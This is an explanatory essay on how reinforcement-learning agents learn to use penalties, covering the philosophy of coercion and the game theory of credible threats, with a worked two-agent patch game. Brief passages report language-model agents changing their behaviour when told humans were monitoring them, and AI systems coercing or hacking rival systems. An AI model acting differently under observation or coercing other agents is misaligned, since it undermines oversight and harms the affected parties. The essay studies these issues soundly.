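# Coercion and credible threats among learning agents

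## Learning agents that can penalise one another

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), agents learn at the same time, by trial and reward, in a shared environment. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2023) lists traffic control, teams of robots and multiplayer games among its uses. Researchers also use MARL to study how agents with separate interests behave when they want the same resource. In many of these studies, an agent can fine a rival or fire a beam that temporarily removes it from the game. The question here is what the other agents learn when only one agent in the population can penalise others in this way.

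Agents that are penalised for taking the best resource may learn to leave it alone. The punishing agent would then rarely need to punish, and the population might look orderly to anyone who checked only the rewards. *Can Standard MARL Metrics Distinguish Communicative from Strategic Action?* is motivated by this worry and describes a foraging game with one "Tyrant" agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) lists coercion and extortion among the forms that conflict between AI systems could take, for example when one system hacks another to limit its resources. Simulated games are much simpler than that, but they let an experimenter decide which agents can penalise others and how large the penalty is, and run the same population again with the penalty switched off.

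A *penaliser* is an agent that can unilaterally lower another agent's reward. The *target* is the agent that is or could be penalised. An agent *yields* when it gives up an option or resource it would otherwise have taken.

### How the agents learn

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and picks an action. Its *policy* is the rule that turns an observation into an action, or into a probability for each action. At each step the agent receives a *reward*, a number that scores what just happened to it. The *return* is the sum of its rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) multiplied rewards by 0.99 for every step of delay, so an apple worth 1 now was worth about 0.78 if it came 25 steps later. An agent learns by changing its policy to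 raise its expected return.

The usual mathematical setting is a *Markov game*, also called a stochastic game. Huh and Mohapatra define it as a set of agents, a set of states, the actions open to each agent, a reward function for each agent, and a rule giving the probability of each next state based on the current state and all the agents' actions. Because both the rewards and the next state depend on what every agent does, one agent can penalise another either by lowering its reward directly or by bringing about a state in which it can earn less.

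Most of the experiments below use one of two learning methods. In *Q-learning*, the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return it will get if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step it adjusts the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ the next state, $\gamma$ the discount factor (0.99 in the example above) and $\alpha$ the learning rate. For example, say the old estimate is 2 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. If the action brings a reward of 3 and no further reward follows, the new estimate is 2.1. A *policy-gradient* method adjusts the policy itself, making an action more probable if it turned out better than expected and less probable if it turned out worse.

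Either kind of learner needs *exploration*, which means sometimes trying actions that do not look best. Leibo and colleagues' agents acted at random with a probability that fell from 1.0 to 0.1 during training, and otherwise took the action with the highest estimate. Exploration matters for penalties because a simple learner discovers that an action draws a penalty by taking it, and a penaliser discovers what its penalty achieves by using it.

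Two ideas from game theory describe where such learning might settle. A *best response* is a policy that earns an agent the highest return available against the others' policies. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every agent's policy is a best response to the others', so no agent gains by changing alone. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) illustrates both with the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting is the best response to either choice, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both agents would get more if both cooperated. There is also no general guarantee that learning agents will reach an equilibrium.

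Part of the difficulty is that simple learners treat the other agents as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán explains that this is correct while the others' policies stay fixed, because the learner then faces an ordinary single-agent problem. It fails once the others are learning too, because the same action in the same state can go unpunished early in training and draw a penalty later. Leibo and colleagues deliberately accepted this limitation. Their agents do not reason about one another's learning, and each is affected by the other only through its own slowly changing experience. Such an agent can still learn to avoid a penalised action without modelling the penaliser's aims, because it only needs to assign the action a low estimated value.

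### What a penalty takes away

The simplest penalty subtracts reward. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) gave each of five agents a fining beam. A hit subtracted 50 from the target's reward and 1 from the firing agent's, and a miss subtracted nothing. Apples were the only source of positive reward and were worth 1 each, so one fine cancelled the reward from fifty apples. The target stayed where it was and could keep harvesting.

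In one of their games, Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby and never grow back in an area the agents have stripped bare. Ordinary learners failed to sustain the apples. The researchers then gave one of the five agents an extra negative reward whenever it fell behind the others. That agent learned to fine over-harvesters, and the apples lasted. The population lost a huge amount of reward to fines along the way, and any judgement that a penalty worked should take such losses into account.

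An agent can penalise another by temporarily removing it from the game, so that the target loses time but no points. Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the early model for this, a two-player game called Gathering, in 2017. Two agents moved around a grid collecting apples worth 1 each, which grew back after a set number of frames. Either agent could fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits removed the other from the game for a set number of frames. A hit changed neither agent's score. DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation* explains that the shooter benefited by having the apples to itself while the other agent was gone.

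The researchers trained agents for 40 million steps under many combinations of apple regrowth and removal time, and counted how often they fired. The agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarcer or removal lasted longer. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were more aggressive, but even they did not learn to fire when apples were very abundant, since a single agent could not collect apples as fast as they regrew. Agents with larger neural networks were also more aggressive, probably because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. Agents that trained on a larger store of past experience were less aggressive. The researchers attribute this to the extra experience helping agents dodge the beam more than it helped them aim it.

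Leibo and colleagues also matched aggressive policies against peaceful ones and tabulated the returns. When the returns formed a social dilemma (a game in which individual gain conflicts with the joint good), it was usually a prisoner's dilemma.

Gathering is good evidence that agents will learn to use a penalty that benefits them, but much weaker evidence about threats. A *threat* is a conditional policy of penalising the target if it does, or fails to do, a certain thing. Removing a rival frees up apples at once, whatever the rival has done or does next, and a count of shots cannot show whether the shooting depended on the rival's behaviour.

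A penaliser can also destroy or confiscate what the target holds. In Territory, one of the games in the Melting Pot test suite, players claim walls, and each active wall gives its owner reward at a rate of 0.01 per step. Two hits from a beam destroy a wall permanently, according to *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), so an owner that loses a wall with 500 steps to go loses about 5 units of expected reward. The beam can also remove players from the game permanently. In the version that *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes, everything a removed player had claimed becomes unclaimed. The attacker can then claim those walls for itself, which it cannot do with walls it has destroyed.

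### Who pays, and who can penalise

Penalties differ in how much the penaliser gives up to impose them. An agent using the fining beam loses 1 unit of reward per hit. A removal beam may carry no explicit loss for the agent that fires it, but that agent gives up time it could spend collecting apples. The penaliser gives up almost nothing in a small two-agent game, also by Hughes and colleagues. The agents sit in separate rooms, one of which starts with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent can press a button that removes all the apples remaining in the richer agent's room, without losing any of its own.

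Agents that learned only from their own apples did not press the button, but agents with an added aversion to falling behind did. An agent needs a reason to use a penalty, even one with almost no downside. In Gathering, the reason was the benefit of removing the other agent, and in the button game it was a built-in preference. A threat has to benefit the penaliser more slowly, through what the target does later. This raises the problem of credibility, which is whether the penaliser would really carry out the penalty.

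The other difference is who can penalise whom. In Gathering and Harvest, every agent has the beam, so the penalty is mutual. Two aggressive agents in Gathering typically took turns tagging each other, so each got some time alone with the apples. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the danger of retaliation gives agents that police others a reason to leave one another alone. A one-sided penalty removes that danger. One-sided penalties have also been studied less. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) observes that work on these dilemmas rarely deals with agents that have different actions or reward functions.

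An early exception, close to the opening question, is *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). It put twelve Q-learning agents in a field of apples that, as in Harvest, grow back only where other apples remain. One hit from the beam removed an agent for 25 steps.

When all twelve agents had the beam, they got no benefit from it at first and quickly learned not to use it. By about episode 900 they harvested so efficiently that they began to strip the field, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. They then learned that tagging a rival left more apples for the tagger. As tagging spread, the harvest recovered because fewer agents were in the field at any moment. With the beam disabled, agents learned much less sustainable policies. Late in training, an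 agent earned more by tagging than by not tagging, however many of the others tagged, so the equilibrium was for all twelve to tag. The average return, however, was highest when seven agents did not tag.

The researchers then let only one of the twelve agents use the beam. That agent learned to hold a territory smaller than the area the others moved over. It kept them out, harvested its apples sustainably and earned more than they did. The other eleven generally did not learn to limit their harvesting, and exhausted the apples in the much larger area left to them.

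This only partly shows what the other agents learn. The eleven ended up outside the good territory, but the main evidence is each agent's range and return, which do not show why. They may have learned to keep away, which would be yielding, or they may have kept wandering in and spent the time removed from the game. The "peace" score that Perolat and colleagues introduced, based on how much of the time agents are untagged, is ambiguous in a similar way. It would be high both in a population with nothing to fight over and in one whose targets had learned to stay out of range. Tagging and the peace score are both still in use. Players in *SocialJax* (2025), a newer set of test games, defend rooms of apples by zapping intruders, and *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) reports the peace score for a commons game with tagging.

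### The patch game

The patch game has only two agents, Weak and Strong, and each makes one decision, so every outcome can be listed. Each round, a patch of food gives 4 units.

Weak moves first. If Weak chooses Take, it gets 3 units and Strong gets 1. If Weak chooses Yield, it gets 1 and Strong gets 3. Strong sees the choice and then decides whether to penalise Weak. A penalty takes 3 units from Weak and 0.5 from Strong. Weak cannot penalise Strong.

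| Weak's choice | Strong's choice | Weak's payoff | Strong's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Take | Do not penalise | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Take | Penalise | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Yield | Do not penalise | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Yield | Penalise | −2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Only Strong can use the penalty, which deducts reward from the other agent and also reduces Strong's own reward. It destroys food without moving any to Strong, so the total drops from 4 to 0.5 whenever Strong uses it.

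Because Strong moves second, its policy must specify a reply to each of Weak's choices. Without randomisation, Strong has four policies: never penalise, always penalise, penalise only after Take, and penalise only after Yield. Weak has two, Take and Yield. The agents can play one round or many. In repeated play, the patch refills each round, and only what the agents remember or have learned carries over.

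## When a penalty counts as coercion

Suppose that in the patch game Strong penalises Weak only after Weak plays Take. Weak then gets 0 from taking and 1 from yielding, so it does better by yielding. Most people would probably call this coercion. Saying exactly why is harder, and most recent philosophy on the subject starts from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reduces Nozick's account to six conditions. P coerces Q when (1) P wants to stop Q from doing A, (2) P tells Q something to that end, (3) P's claim is that if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A worse for Q than not doing it, (4) Q believes the claim, (5) Q doesn't do A, and (6) Q refrains at least partly to avoid the consequence.

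Strong sends Weak no message, so the account needs some adjustment for learning agents. A conditional policy, which the target can learn about from experience, replaces the message. *Coercion* then means getting a target to yield because the penaliser would otherwise make it worse off than a stated baseline.

Under this definition, coercion requires the target to yield. If Weak keeps taking the patch and incurring the penalty, Strong has penalised it without coercing it. According to Kiener's *Coercion*, most philosophers accept a success condition of this kind, though some treat coercion as a technique that can fail. The minority view has some merit, because whether a threat works may depend on the victim's mood or, for learning agents, on chance events early in training. It therefore helps to describe the penaliser's policy separately from the target's response.

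The penalty also has to be the reason for yielding. Kiener imagines a robbery victim who thinks the gun is fake and hands over the money out of pity. The robber gets the money without coercing the victim. Likewise, an agent that leaves a guarded patch because it has found better food elsewhere has not been coerced.

### Force, persuasion, deception and deterrence

Force works regardless of what the target chooses, so a beam that removes an agent from the game for 25 steps is force for those 25 steps. If the agent later stays away to avoid another hit, it is responding to a threat. Perolat and colleagues' experiment with a single tagger did not show whether force or the threat of it kept the other agents away.

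Some philosophers reject the distinction between force and threats. *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson, 2010) criticises the usual focus on pressure through threats. The Stanford entry describes Anderson's alternative, which treats force and threats as two uses of the same power to enforce a decision. Prisons, for example, hold people with both walls and penalties for escaping. This is a good argument for studying the two together, but they still need separate names here because force can work on an agent that learns nothing.

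Coercion changes the incentives attached to the target's options by threatening and imposing penalties, while persuasion and deception change what the target believes or prefers. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo et al., 2026) defines persuasion as supplying information, arguments or framings that make the target prefer the requested action. Deception supplies false premises.

A successful bluff counts as coercion under Nozick's conditions, which only require the target to believe the threat. The definition used here treats it as deception instead, because the penaliser would not have made the target worse off. The target may behave the same way whether the threat is real or a bluff.

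A threat can be used to deter someone, meaning to stop them from doing something they have not yet done. Strong's policy both deters Weak from taking the patch and coerces Weak. But an expected loss can deter without being a threat. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on Nozick's essay, describes an employer facing a union vote. An employer who would rather stay open, but commits to closing if the union wins, is threatening the workers. An employer who would close anyway if the union wins, and says so only to inform the workers, is warning them. The handout lists as disputed the case of an employer who does prefer to close but announces it to sway the vote.

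The agents in Gathering fired to have the apples to themselves, so they resemble the employer who would close anyway. A rival that learned to keep its distance from such an agent would be avoiding something more like a hazard than a threat.

### Threats and offers

Threats and offers have the same form: if you do this, I will do that. The Stanford entry separates them by comparing the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline. A robber's victim who refuses to pay gets hurt, which is worse than an ordinary walk home, so the robber has made a threat. A customer who turns down a holiday package goes without it, as usual, so the salesman has made an offer. A proposal that rewards compliance and punishes refusal still counts as a threat by this method.

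Let $B$ be the target's baseline payoff from the disputed option, $T$ its payoff from that option under the penaliser's policy, and $Y$ its payoff from yielding. The policy threatens the target if $T < B$, and a target that maximises its payoff yields if $Y > T$. In the patch game without penalties, Weak gets 3 from taking, so $B = 3$. If Strong penalises only after Take, $T = 0$ and $Y = 1$, so the policy threatens Weak, and Weak yields if it maximises its payoff.

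Strong could not have achieved this with an offer. To make yielding worth more than 3 to Weak, Strong would have to hand over more than 2 of its 3 units. That would leave it with less than the 1 unit it gets when Weak takes the patch. With the threat, Strong keeps all 3 units as long as Weak yields.

Some threats seem too small to coerce anyone. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, counts a threat as coercive only if the gap between complying and refusing, $Y - T$ in the notation above, reaches some threshold $n$. A highwayman's threat to kill clearly meets the threshold and a threat to tie someone's shoelaces together clearly doesn't, but Zimmerman doubts that anyone can set it precisely. The gap in the patch game is 1 unit. If the penalty were 2.1 units instead of 3, the gap would shrink to 0.1, but a payoff-maximising Weak would still yield. For simulated agents, it seems better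 to report the size of the gap than to argue over a threshold.

### The baseline problem

Whether a penalty counts as coercion depends on the baseline it is compared with. Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. The two often agree, since robbers' victims can usually expect to go unharmed and also have a right to. They differ in Nozick's best-known example, in which a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip one day's beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen.

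The patch game can produce the same puzzle. Suppose Strong first penalises Weak whatever Weak does. Weak gets 0 from taking and −2 from yielding, so it takes. Strong then switches to penalising only after Take. Weak now yields and gets 1, which is 1 more than it got in the earlier rounds but 2 less than it would get in a game without penalties. An experimenter who treated the earlier rounds as normal would conclude that Strong had made Weak an offer.

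When the two baselines give different answers, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat. Nozick also imagined a drug supplier who refuses to sell an addict the usual dose unless the addict also does something unpleasant. The addict prefers what usually happens, so this proposal is a threat too. Michael Gorr argued that if preferences matter when the baselines give different answers, they should also matter when the answers are the same. The Stanford entry objects that this would count far too many proposals as coercive. Workers would presumably prefer to be paid for doing nothing, so an employer who said shirkers would lose their jobs would be coercing them.

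Other philosophers use only the moral baseline. On Alan Wertheimer's influential account, to threaten someone is to propose making them worse off than they ought to be, and the threat is coercive only if they have no reasonable choice except to give in. This account handles the cases of the slave owner and the employer well. Zimmerman objects that it makes every dispute about coercion depend on a prior dispute about rights. We would have to decide whether a wage bargain is just before we could tell whether it is coercive, and by then we would no longer need to know whether it is coercive.

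Zimmerman's alternative doesn't appeal to rights. He concedes that the slave owner makes an offer, but argues that it is coercive because the owner actively prevents the slave from being in another feasible situation that the slave would strongly prefer. His example is of two factory owners on an island. One kidnaps a worker, strands him there and offers him a terrible job. The other, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, offers him an equally terrible job. In Zimmerman's view, both exploit the worker, but only the kidnapper coerces him.

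For simulated agents, the most useful default is a *penalty-free baseline*, meaning what the target would get if the penaliser could not penalise it. Like Zimmerman's account, it depends on what the penaliser is preventing, and it requires no theory of rights. An experimenter can measure it by switching the penalty off.

Testing for coercion by removing the penalty requires choosing whether the agents keep their old policies or learn new ones. Keeping the policies fixed isolates the penalty's immediate effect. Retraining the agents shows how they would have learned to behave without it, which could be worse for everyone. For example, Perolat and colleagues' agents learned much less sustainable policies when the penalty beam was disabled. Anyone claiming coercion should state which comparison they used.

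### Four test cases

A fine for over-harvesting a commons may or may not count as coercion, depending on the baseline. With policies held fixed, an over-harvester is worse off with the fine than without it, so the fine coerces the agent if it holds back for that reason. On Wertheimer's account, the fine probably isn't coercive, because nobody is entitled to strip the commons bare. If policies are retrained, the agent might even collect more apples with fines than without them, because the others hold back too. The Stanford entry makes a similar point about laws against theft, which take away one option but make it possible to own and trade things.

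A sanction that upholds a shared rule differs from a private demand in its justification, even if the penalty is identical. Craig Carr gives the example of a coach who will pull a player from the game for ignoring the plan. Carr sees no loss of freedom because the conventions of the sport allow the coach to do this. In a simulation, one could check whether the agent imposing fines keeps to the limit it enforces, and whether the fined agents are better off overall after their fines are subtracted. In Hughes and colleagues' version of Harvest, the agent that fined over-harvesters was driven by an aversion to earning less than others, so the fines alone do not show that it was upholding a rule.

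It still makes sense to call the fine coercive, because an agent that can enforce a sensible limit can usually enforce a selfish one with the same beam, and we would want to track that power in both cases. "Coercive" here does not mean "wrong". Kiener notes that on non-moral accounts of coercion, a police officer who threatens to shoot an armed suspect is coercing the suspect, even if the threat is legitimate.

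In the patch game, Strong penalises Weak for touching a patch that Strong merely wants. This is clearly coercion on the penalty-free baseline, and also on a moral baseline if Weak is free to take the food. But if the designer declared the patch to be Strong's property, the moral verdict could reverse without any change in the payoffs or in what either agent learns. Zimmerman discusses a similar pair of cases. In the first, P steals Q's car and offers to return it if Q does a disagreeable task. In the second, the car was P's to begin with, and Q had stolen it. Zimmerman calls the first offer coercive but is unsure about the second.

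**Withdrawal of help the target relied on.** Suppose Strong has been giving Weak an extra 2.5 units every round, without reducing its own payoff, and then decides to give them only when Weak yields. Weak used to get 5.5 by taking the patch. Now it gets 3 by taking and 3.5 by yielding, so it yields. This is a threat if the baseline is continued help, but an offer if the baseline is never having been helped, because Weak can still take the patch and get 3.

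Philosophers' examples include both coercive and non-coercive penalties. In Zimmerman's view, a donor who threatens to stop funding a college unless it admits more women makes a coercive threat, even though the donor never had to give anything. A merchant who raises prices usually just makes a less attractive offer, since customers can shop elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* describes someone who demands a huge payment for an easy rescue from drowning. On a rights-based account, this demand may not even be a threat if refusing to help violates no right.

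Based on these cases, I think the most important factor is whether the target can fall back on something else. If Weak never learned to forage elsewhere because Strong always helped, losing that help could leave Weak worse off than if Strong had never helped. Strong might also be blocking the other sources of food. Either would be a much stronger reason to call it coercion than the fact that Strong stopped helping.

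When an agent keeps away from a penaliser that has never penalised, this could be coercion. If Weak can work out that Strong would penalise it for taking, it may yield from the first round, and Strong never has to use the penalty. But a simple Q-learner that has never encountered a penalty has had no chance to learn to avoid one. If it keeps away, it must have some other reason or have learned the habit in an earlier environment.

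It is also possible that Strong would never penalise Weak. In that case there is no threat, and Weak's yielding is a mistake or a coincidence, but Strong still has the power to penalise. Philip Pettit and others in the republican tradition hold that one agent *dominates* another if it could impose its will at any time, even if it rarely does. Domination depends on what Strong can do, whereas coercion also requires that Weak yield because of what Strong would do. We cannot tell from a record of peaceful rounds whether Strong coerces Weak or only dominates it.

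### Agreement without reasons

Two agents that never fight may look as if they have reached an agreement. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas's 1981 distinction between *communicative action* and *strategic action* seems relevant here. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (Covas and Hidalgo Toledo, 2026) summarises it. In communicative action, people coordinate by recognising one another's claims to be saying something true, right and sincere. In strategic action, they aim at success and choose what to do by calculating how others will respond.

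*Can Standard MARL Metrics Distinguish Communicative from Strategic Action?* applies this distinction to its foraging game and argues that a population can earn high rewards without reaching a justified consensus. But foraging agents that exchange no reasons cannot reach one in Habermas's sense, with or without a Tyrant. Even in a symmetric population, where no agent can penalise another and so none is coerced, the agents do not act communicatively.

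Habermas's category of strategic action is much broader than coercion. An introduction to Habermas from Tufts University gives both paying and threatening someone as examples. His distinction between strategic and communicative action therefore does not answer the useful question about agents without language, which is whether they yield because of a penalty.

Language models can at least exchange arguments, so it makes more sense to ask whether they would accept a claim because of the reasons given for it. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo ran 100 debates among such agents. Vocabulary diversity rose by about 24 to 25 per cent over a debate when the agents were told that humans were monitoring them, and by about 18 per cent when they were told they had only a passive audience. The researchers call this functionally similar to strategic action, but do not claim that the models have intentions. The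 result shows that the models adjust their style to the setting, but not whether reasons would persuade them.

### Programs without a will

One objection is that none of this is really coercion, because a program that maximises reward does not want to dominate anyone and losing reward does not hurt. Kiener reports that almost all theorists think coercion requires a person or group to do the coercing. Some accounts, such as Joel Feinberg's, also depend on the victim feeling psychological pressure, and there is no evidence that a small foraging agent feels any.

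The usual reply is based on how a penalty affects behaviour. Smith and colleagues accept that AI agents may have no experience of harm, but point out that these agents depend on tools, performance metrics and task completion. A penaliser can interfere with any of these, and the target may change its behaviour to prevent that. Lost reward can steer a foraging agent in the same way. Zimmerman, writing about people, remarks in passing that one can coerce many non-human animals, because they too can calculate how best to reach their ends. This suggests that coercion, at least in a thin sense, does not require a human victim.

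We can also read the penaliser's "will" functionally, by asking whether it penalises because of the effect on the target's behaviour. One test would be to train it alongside targets that never change what they do. In the patch game, penalising such a target would only reduce Strong's reward, so a Strong that learns only from its own payoffs should stop. An agent in Gathering, however, might well keep firing to get more apples. Gideon Yaffe, whom the Stanford entry quotes, says that coercers keep track of whether their victims comply and usually switch to a different threat if the first one fails. A penaliser that did this would look much more like a coercer than one that always fired at whatever came near.

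The functional reply leaves out much of what makes coercion matter between people. Zimmerman explains, on broadly Kantian grounds, that coercing a person ignores their capacity to set their own ends, and an agent trained on a fixed reward has no obvious counterpart to that capacity. Coercion can also invalidate a person's consent and reduce their blame for what they do, but a foraging agent that leaves a patch has neither consented to anything nor done anything blameworthy. Experiments with such agents can show which agent gives way and why. Whether anyone has been wronged is a separate question, which matters more when an agent acts for a person, who may be worse off if the task is blocked.

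## What makes a threat credible

Weak has a reason to yield in the patch game only if Strong would penalise a Take. But by the time Strong decides, Weak already has the food. Strong gets 1 if it lets the Take pass and 0.5 if it penalises, so if it cares only about its payoff in this round, it does nothing. Its threat is then empty, and Weak takes the patch if it can work this out.

Nash equilibrium does not rule out empty threats. Suppose Weak yields and Strong's policy is to penalise only after Take. Weak would get 0 instead of 1 by switching to Take, and Strong already has its best payoff, 3. Neither gains by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium, but only because Weak never chooses Take and Strong never has to carry out the penalty.

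Game theorists exclude such cases by looking at subgames. A *subgame* is what remains of a game from some decision point on. In a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, the agents' policies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) traces the idea to Reinhard Selten, who drew on Schelling's work on commitment. In the one-round patch game, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for Weak to take and for Strong never to penalise.

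The Effective Altruism Foundation, in a research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems, reaches the same conclusion about one-off threats between rational agents, but adds that people often behave differently. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the split, which leaves both with nothing. People typically reject unfair splits even though they would get more money by accepting, and AI systems might pick up similar habits from training with other agents. An agent might therefore carry out a threat that subgame perfection rules out, even though doing so would leave it worse off.

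### How sure the target has to be

Let $p$ be the probability that Weak assigns to a penalty after Take. Taking brings 3 without a penalty and 0 with one, so its expected payoff is $3(1-p)$. Yielding brings 1. Weak therefore yields when

$$3(1-p) < 1, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

A harsher penalty lowers this threshold. If the penalty took 6 units instead of 3, Weak would yield at any probability above 1/3. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observed that a threat is too large only if its size makes it hard to believe, since a threat that works never has to be carried out.

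Strong does not have to penalise every time, either. If it penalises 70 per cent of Takes, Weak expects 0.9 from taking and still yields, while Strong's average loss from answering a Take falls from 0.5 to 0.35. In discussing threats that leave something to chance, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits Schelling with the point that a threat is easier to make credible when the threatener expects to lose less by retaliating.

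The 2/3 threshold applies to Weak's estimate of the chance of a penalty, while a threat's credibility depends on what Strong would actually do. If Weak puts that chance at one half, it will defy even a Strong that always penalises, and if it puts the chance at 90 per cent, it will yield even to a bluff.

### Repeating the game

Strong's calculation changes if its response to one Take affects what Weak does afterwards. Suppose Weak has just taken the patch. If Strong penalises, Weak yields in every later round. If Strong lets even one Take pass, Weak takes in every later round and Strong never penalises again. Let $\delta$ be Strong's discount factor per round (the $\gamma$ of the Q-learning formula).

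If Strong penalises, it gets 0.5 now and 3 in every later round:

$$0.5 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = 0.5 + \frac{3\delta}{1-\delta}$$

If it lets the Take pass, it gets 1 now and 1 in every later round:

$$1 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots = 1 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Penalising is better when the first sum is larger. Subtracting $0.5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$ from both sides leaves

$$\frac{2\delta}{1-\delta} > 0.5.$$

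The left side is the later gain of 2 units per round, and the right side is the immediate cost. Multiplying by $1-\delta$ gives $2\delta > 0.5 - 0.5\delta$, so $2.5\delta > 0.5$ and $\delta > 0.2$.

This is easy to satisfy. At the discount factor of 0.99 that Leibo and colleagues used, the later gain is worth 198 units, against a loss of 0.5. The assumption that one penalty restores yielding for good is generous, but Strong can still benefit from penalizing a much more stubborn target. If Weak gives in only after $k$ penalties in a row, the same comparison gives $\delta^k > 0.2$. With $\delta = 0.99$, Strong would still have a net gain if it took 160 penalties.

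Even a patient Strong can make a credible threat only if Weak's later behaviour depends on whether Strong punishes. If Weak takes in every round regardless of what Strong does, each penalty only lowers Strong's payoff by 0.5. "Always take, never penalise" is therefore also a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game, however patient Strong is.

A known final round also undermines Strong's threat. Strong has no reason to penalise in the last round, so Weak takes. Play in the second-to-last round then cannot affect the last, so Strong doesn't penalise there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) makes this argument about a chain store that could fight off a series of local competitors. Selten found the disagreement between the theory and plausible behaviour "disturbing", and suggested that explaining what people do requires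 a theory of limited rationality.

### Punishing a failure to punish

In a *trigger strategy*, an agent keeps to an agreed pattern until someone departs from it, then switches to a punishment. If the switch is permanent, the strategy is a *grim trigger*. In the Academy's example, $n$ identical firms all charge the monopoly price until one undercuts the others. From then on, they all charge the competitive price and earn nothing. An undercutter takes the whole market's profit for one round instead of a share of $1/n$ in every round. The arrangement holds if the discount factor $\delta$ is at least $1 - 1/n$, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.9 for ten.

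The firms' punishment is a return to the equilibrium of the one-round game. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, attribute to James Friedman the general result that, if players are patient enough, such a punishment can sustain any outcome they all prefer to the one-round equilibrium. This punishment cannot make Weak yield in the patch game, because Weak gets 3 units in the one-round equilibrium and only 1 by yielding. To coerce Weak, Strong needs a punishment that leaves Weak with less than it gets in the one-round equilibrium, and that punishment also lowers Strong's own payoff there.

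The theory therefore has to explain why anyone would carry out a punishment that also hurts the punisher. As Fudenberg and Maskin put it, punishers must face punishment if they fail to punish. That seems to start an endless regress, with each level of punishment enforced by the next.

Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, showed that a much simpler scheme is enough. A *simple penal code* consists of one path for normal play and one punishment path for each player. Any player that departs alone from the current path, even if it is someone's punishment path, starts its own punishment path, so a player that resists its own punishment restarts it. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, restate the condition for such a code to be subgame perfect. At every point on every path, a player's gain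 from a one-round departure must not exceed its later loss from starting its own punishment.

The repeated patch game above has this structure. In normal play, Weak yields. After a Take, Strong penalises Weak once and normal play resumes. If Strong does not penalise the Take, Weak punishes Strong by taking the patch from then on. Sparing Weak therefore saves Strong 0.5 now but loses it 2 units in every later round, which is the trade-off in the condition already derived. Weak is willing to carry out this punishment because it prefers taking the patch without a penalty to yielding. Strong's threat is thus credible partly because Weak would exploit any leniency.

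Grim triggers are less clearly credible. *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* (2010) gives a game in which two grim-trigger strategies are not subgame perfect, because one player would rather not carry out the punishment. *Credible equilibrium* (2022) objects to grim triggers even when they are subgame perfect. The players face the same game after a deviation as before it, yet a grim punisher accepts a lower payoff forever to hurt the other player. The punisher might well prefer to ignore the deviation and resume cooperating. This objection is weaker in the patch game, where the punishment lasts one round and Strong then gets its favourite outcome again.

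### Commitment, reputation and the cost of penalising

Strong can also make its threat credible by changing its own options in advance. Schelling's paradox is that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself. In his example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. The seller has to take the lower price or lose the sale. Strong could do the same with a deposit that it loses if it ever lets a Take pass. Any deposit above 0.5 is enough, because Strong would then get less from letting the Take pass than the 0.5 it gets from penalising. If Weak yields, Strong keeps the deposit.

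Schelling also explained how commitments fail. The third party may agree to release the buyer from the bet. The other side has to know about the commitment, so someone who cannot receive messages is hard to threaten. The target may also commit first. If Weak visibly cannot yield, Strong has nothing to gain from a threat. If each commits before learning of the other's commitment, Strong has to penalise and Weak has to take, which leaves them with 0.5 units in total.

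Software may be better than people at making credible commitments. Pricing software, for example, can commit a firm to reacting automatically to a rival's prices. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) discuss smart contracts, programs on a shared digital ledger that carry out an agreement automatically. They warn that whoever decides the order of transactions on the ledger can see other agents' commitments and profit from them. Agents could instead use cryptography to prove that they are running the program they committed to, but in 2023 such proofs made a model the size of GPT-2 run 10 to 20 times slower.

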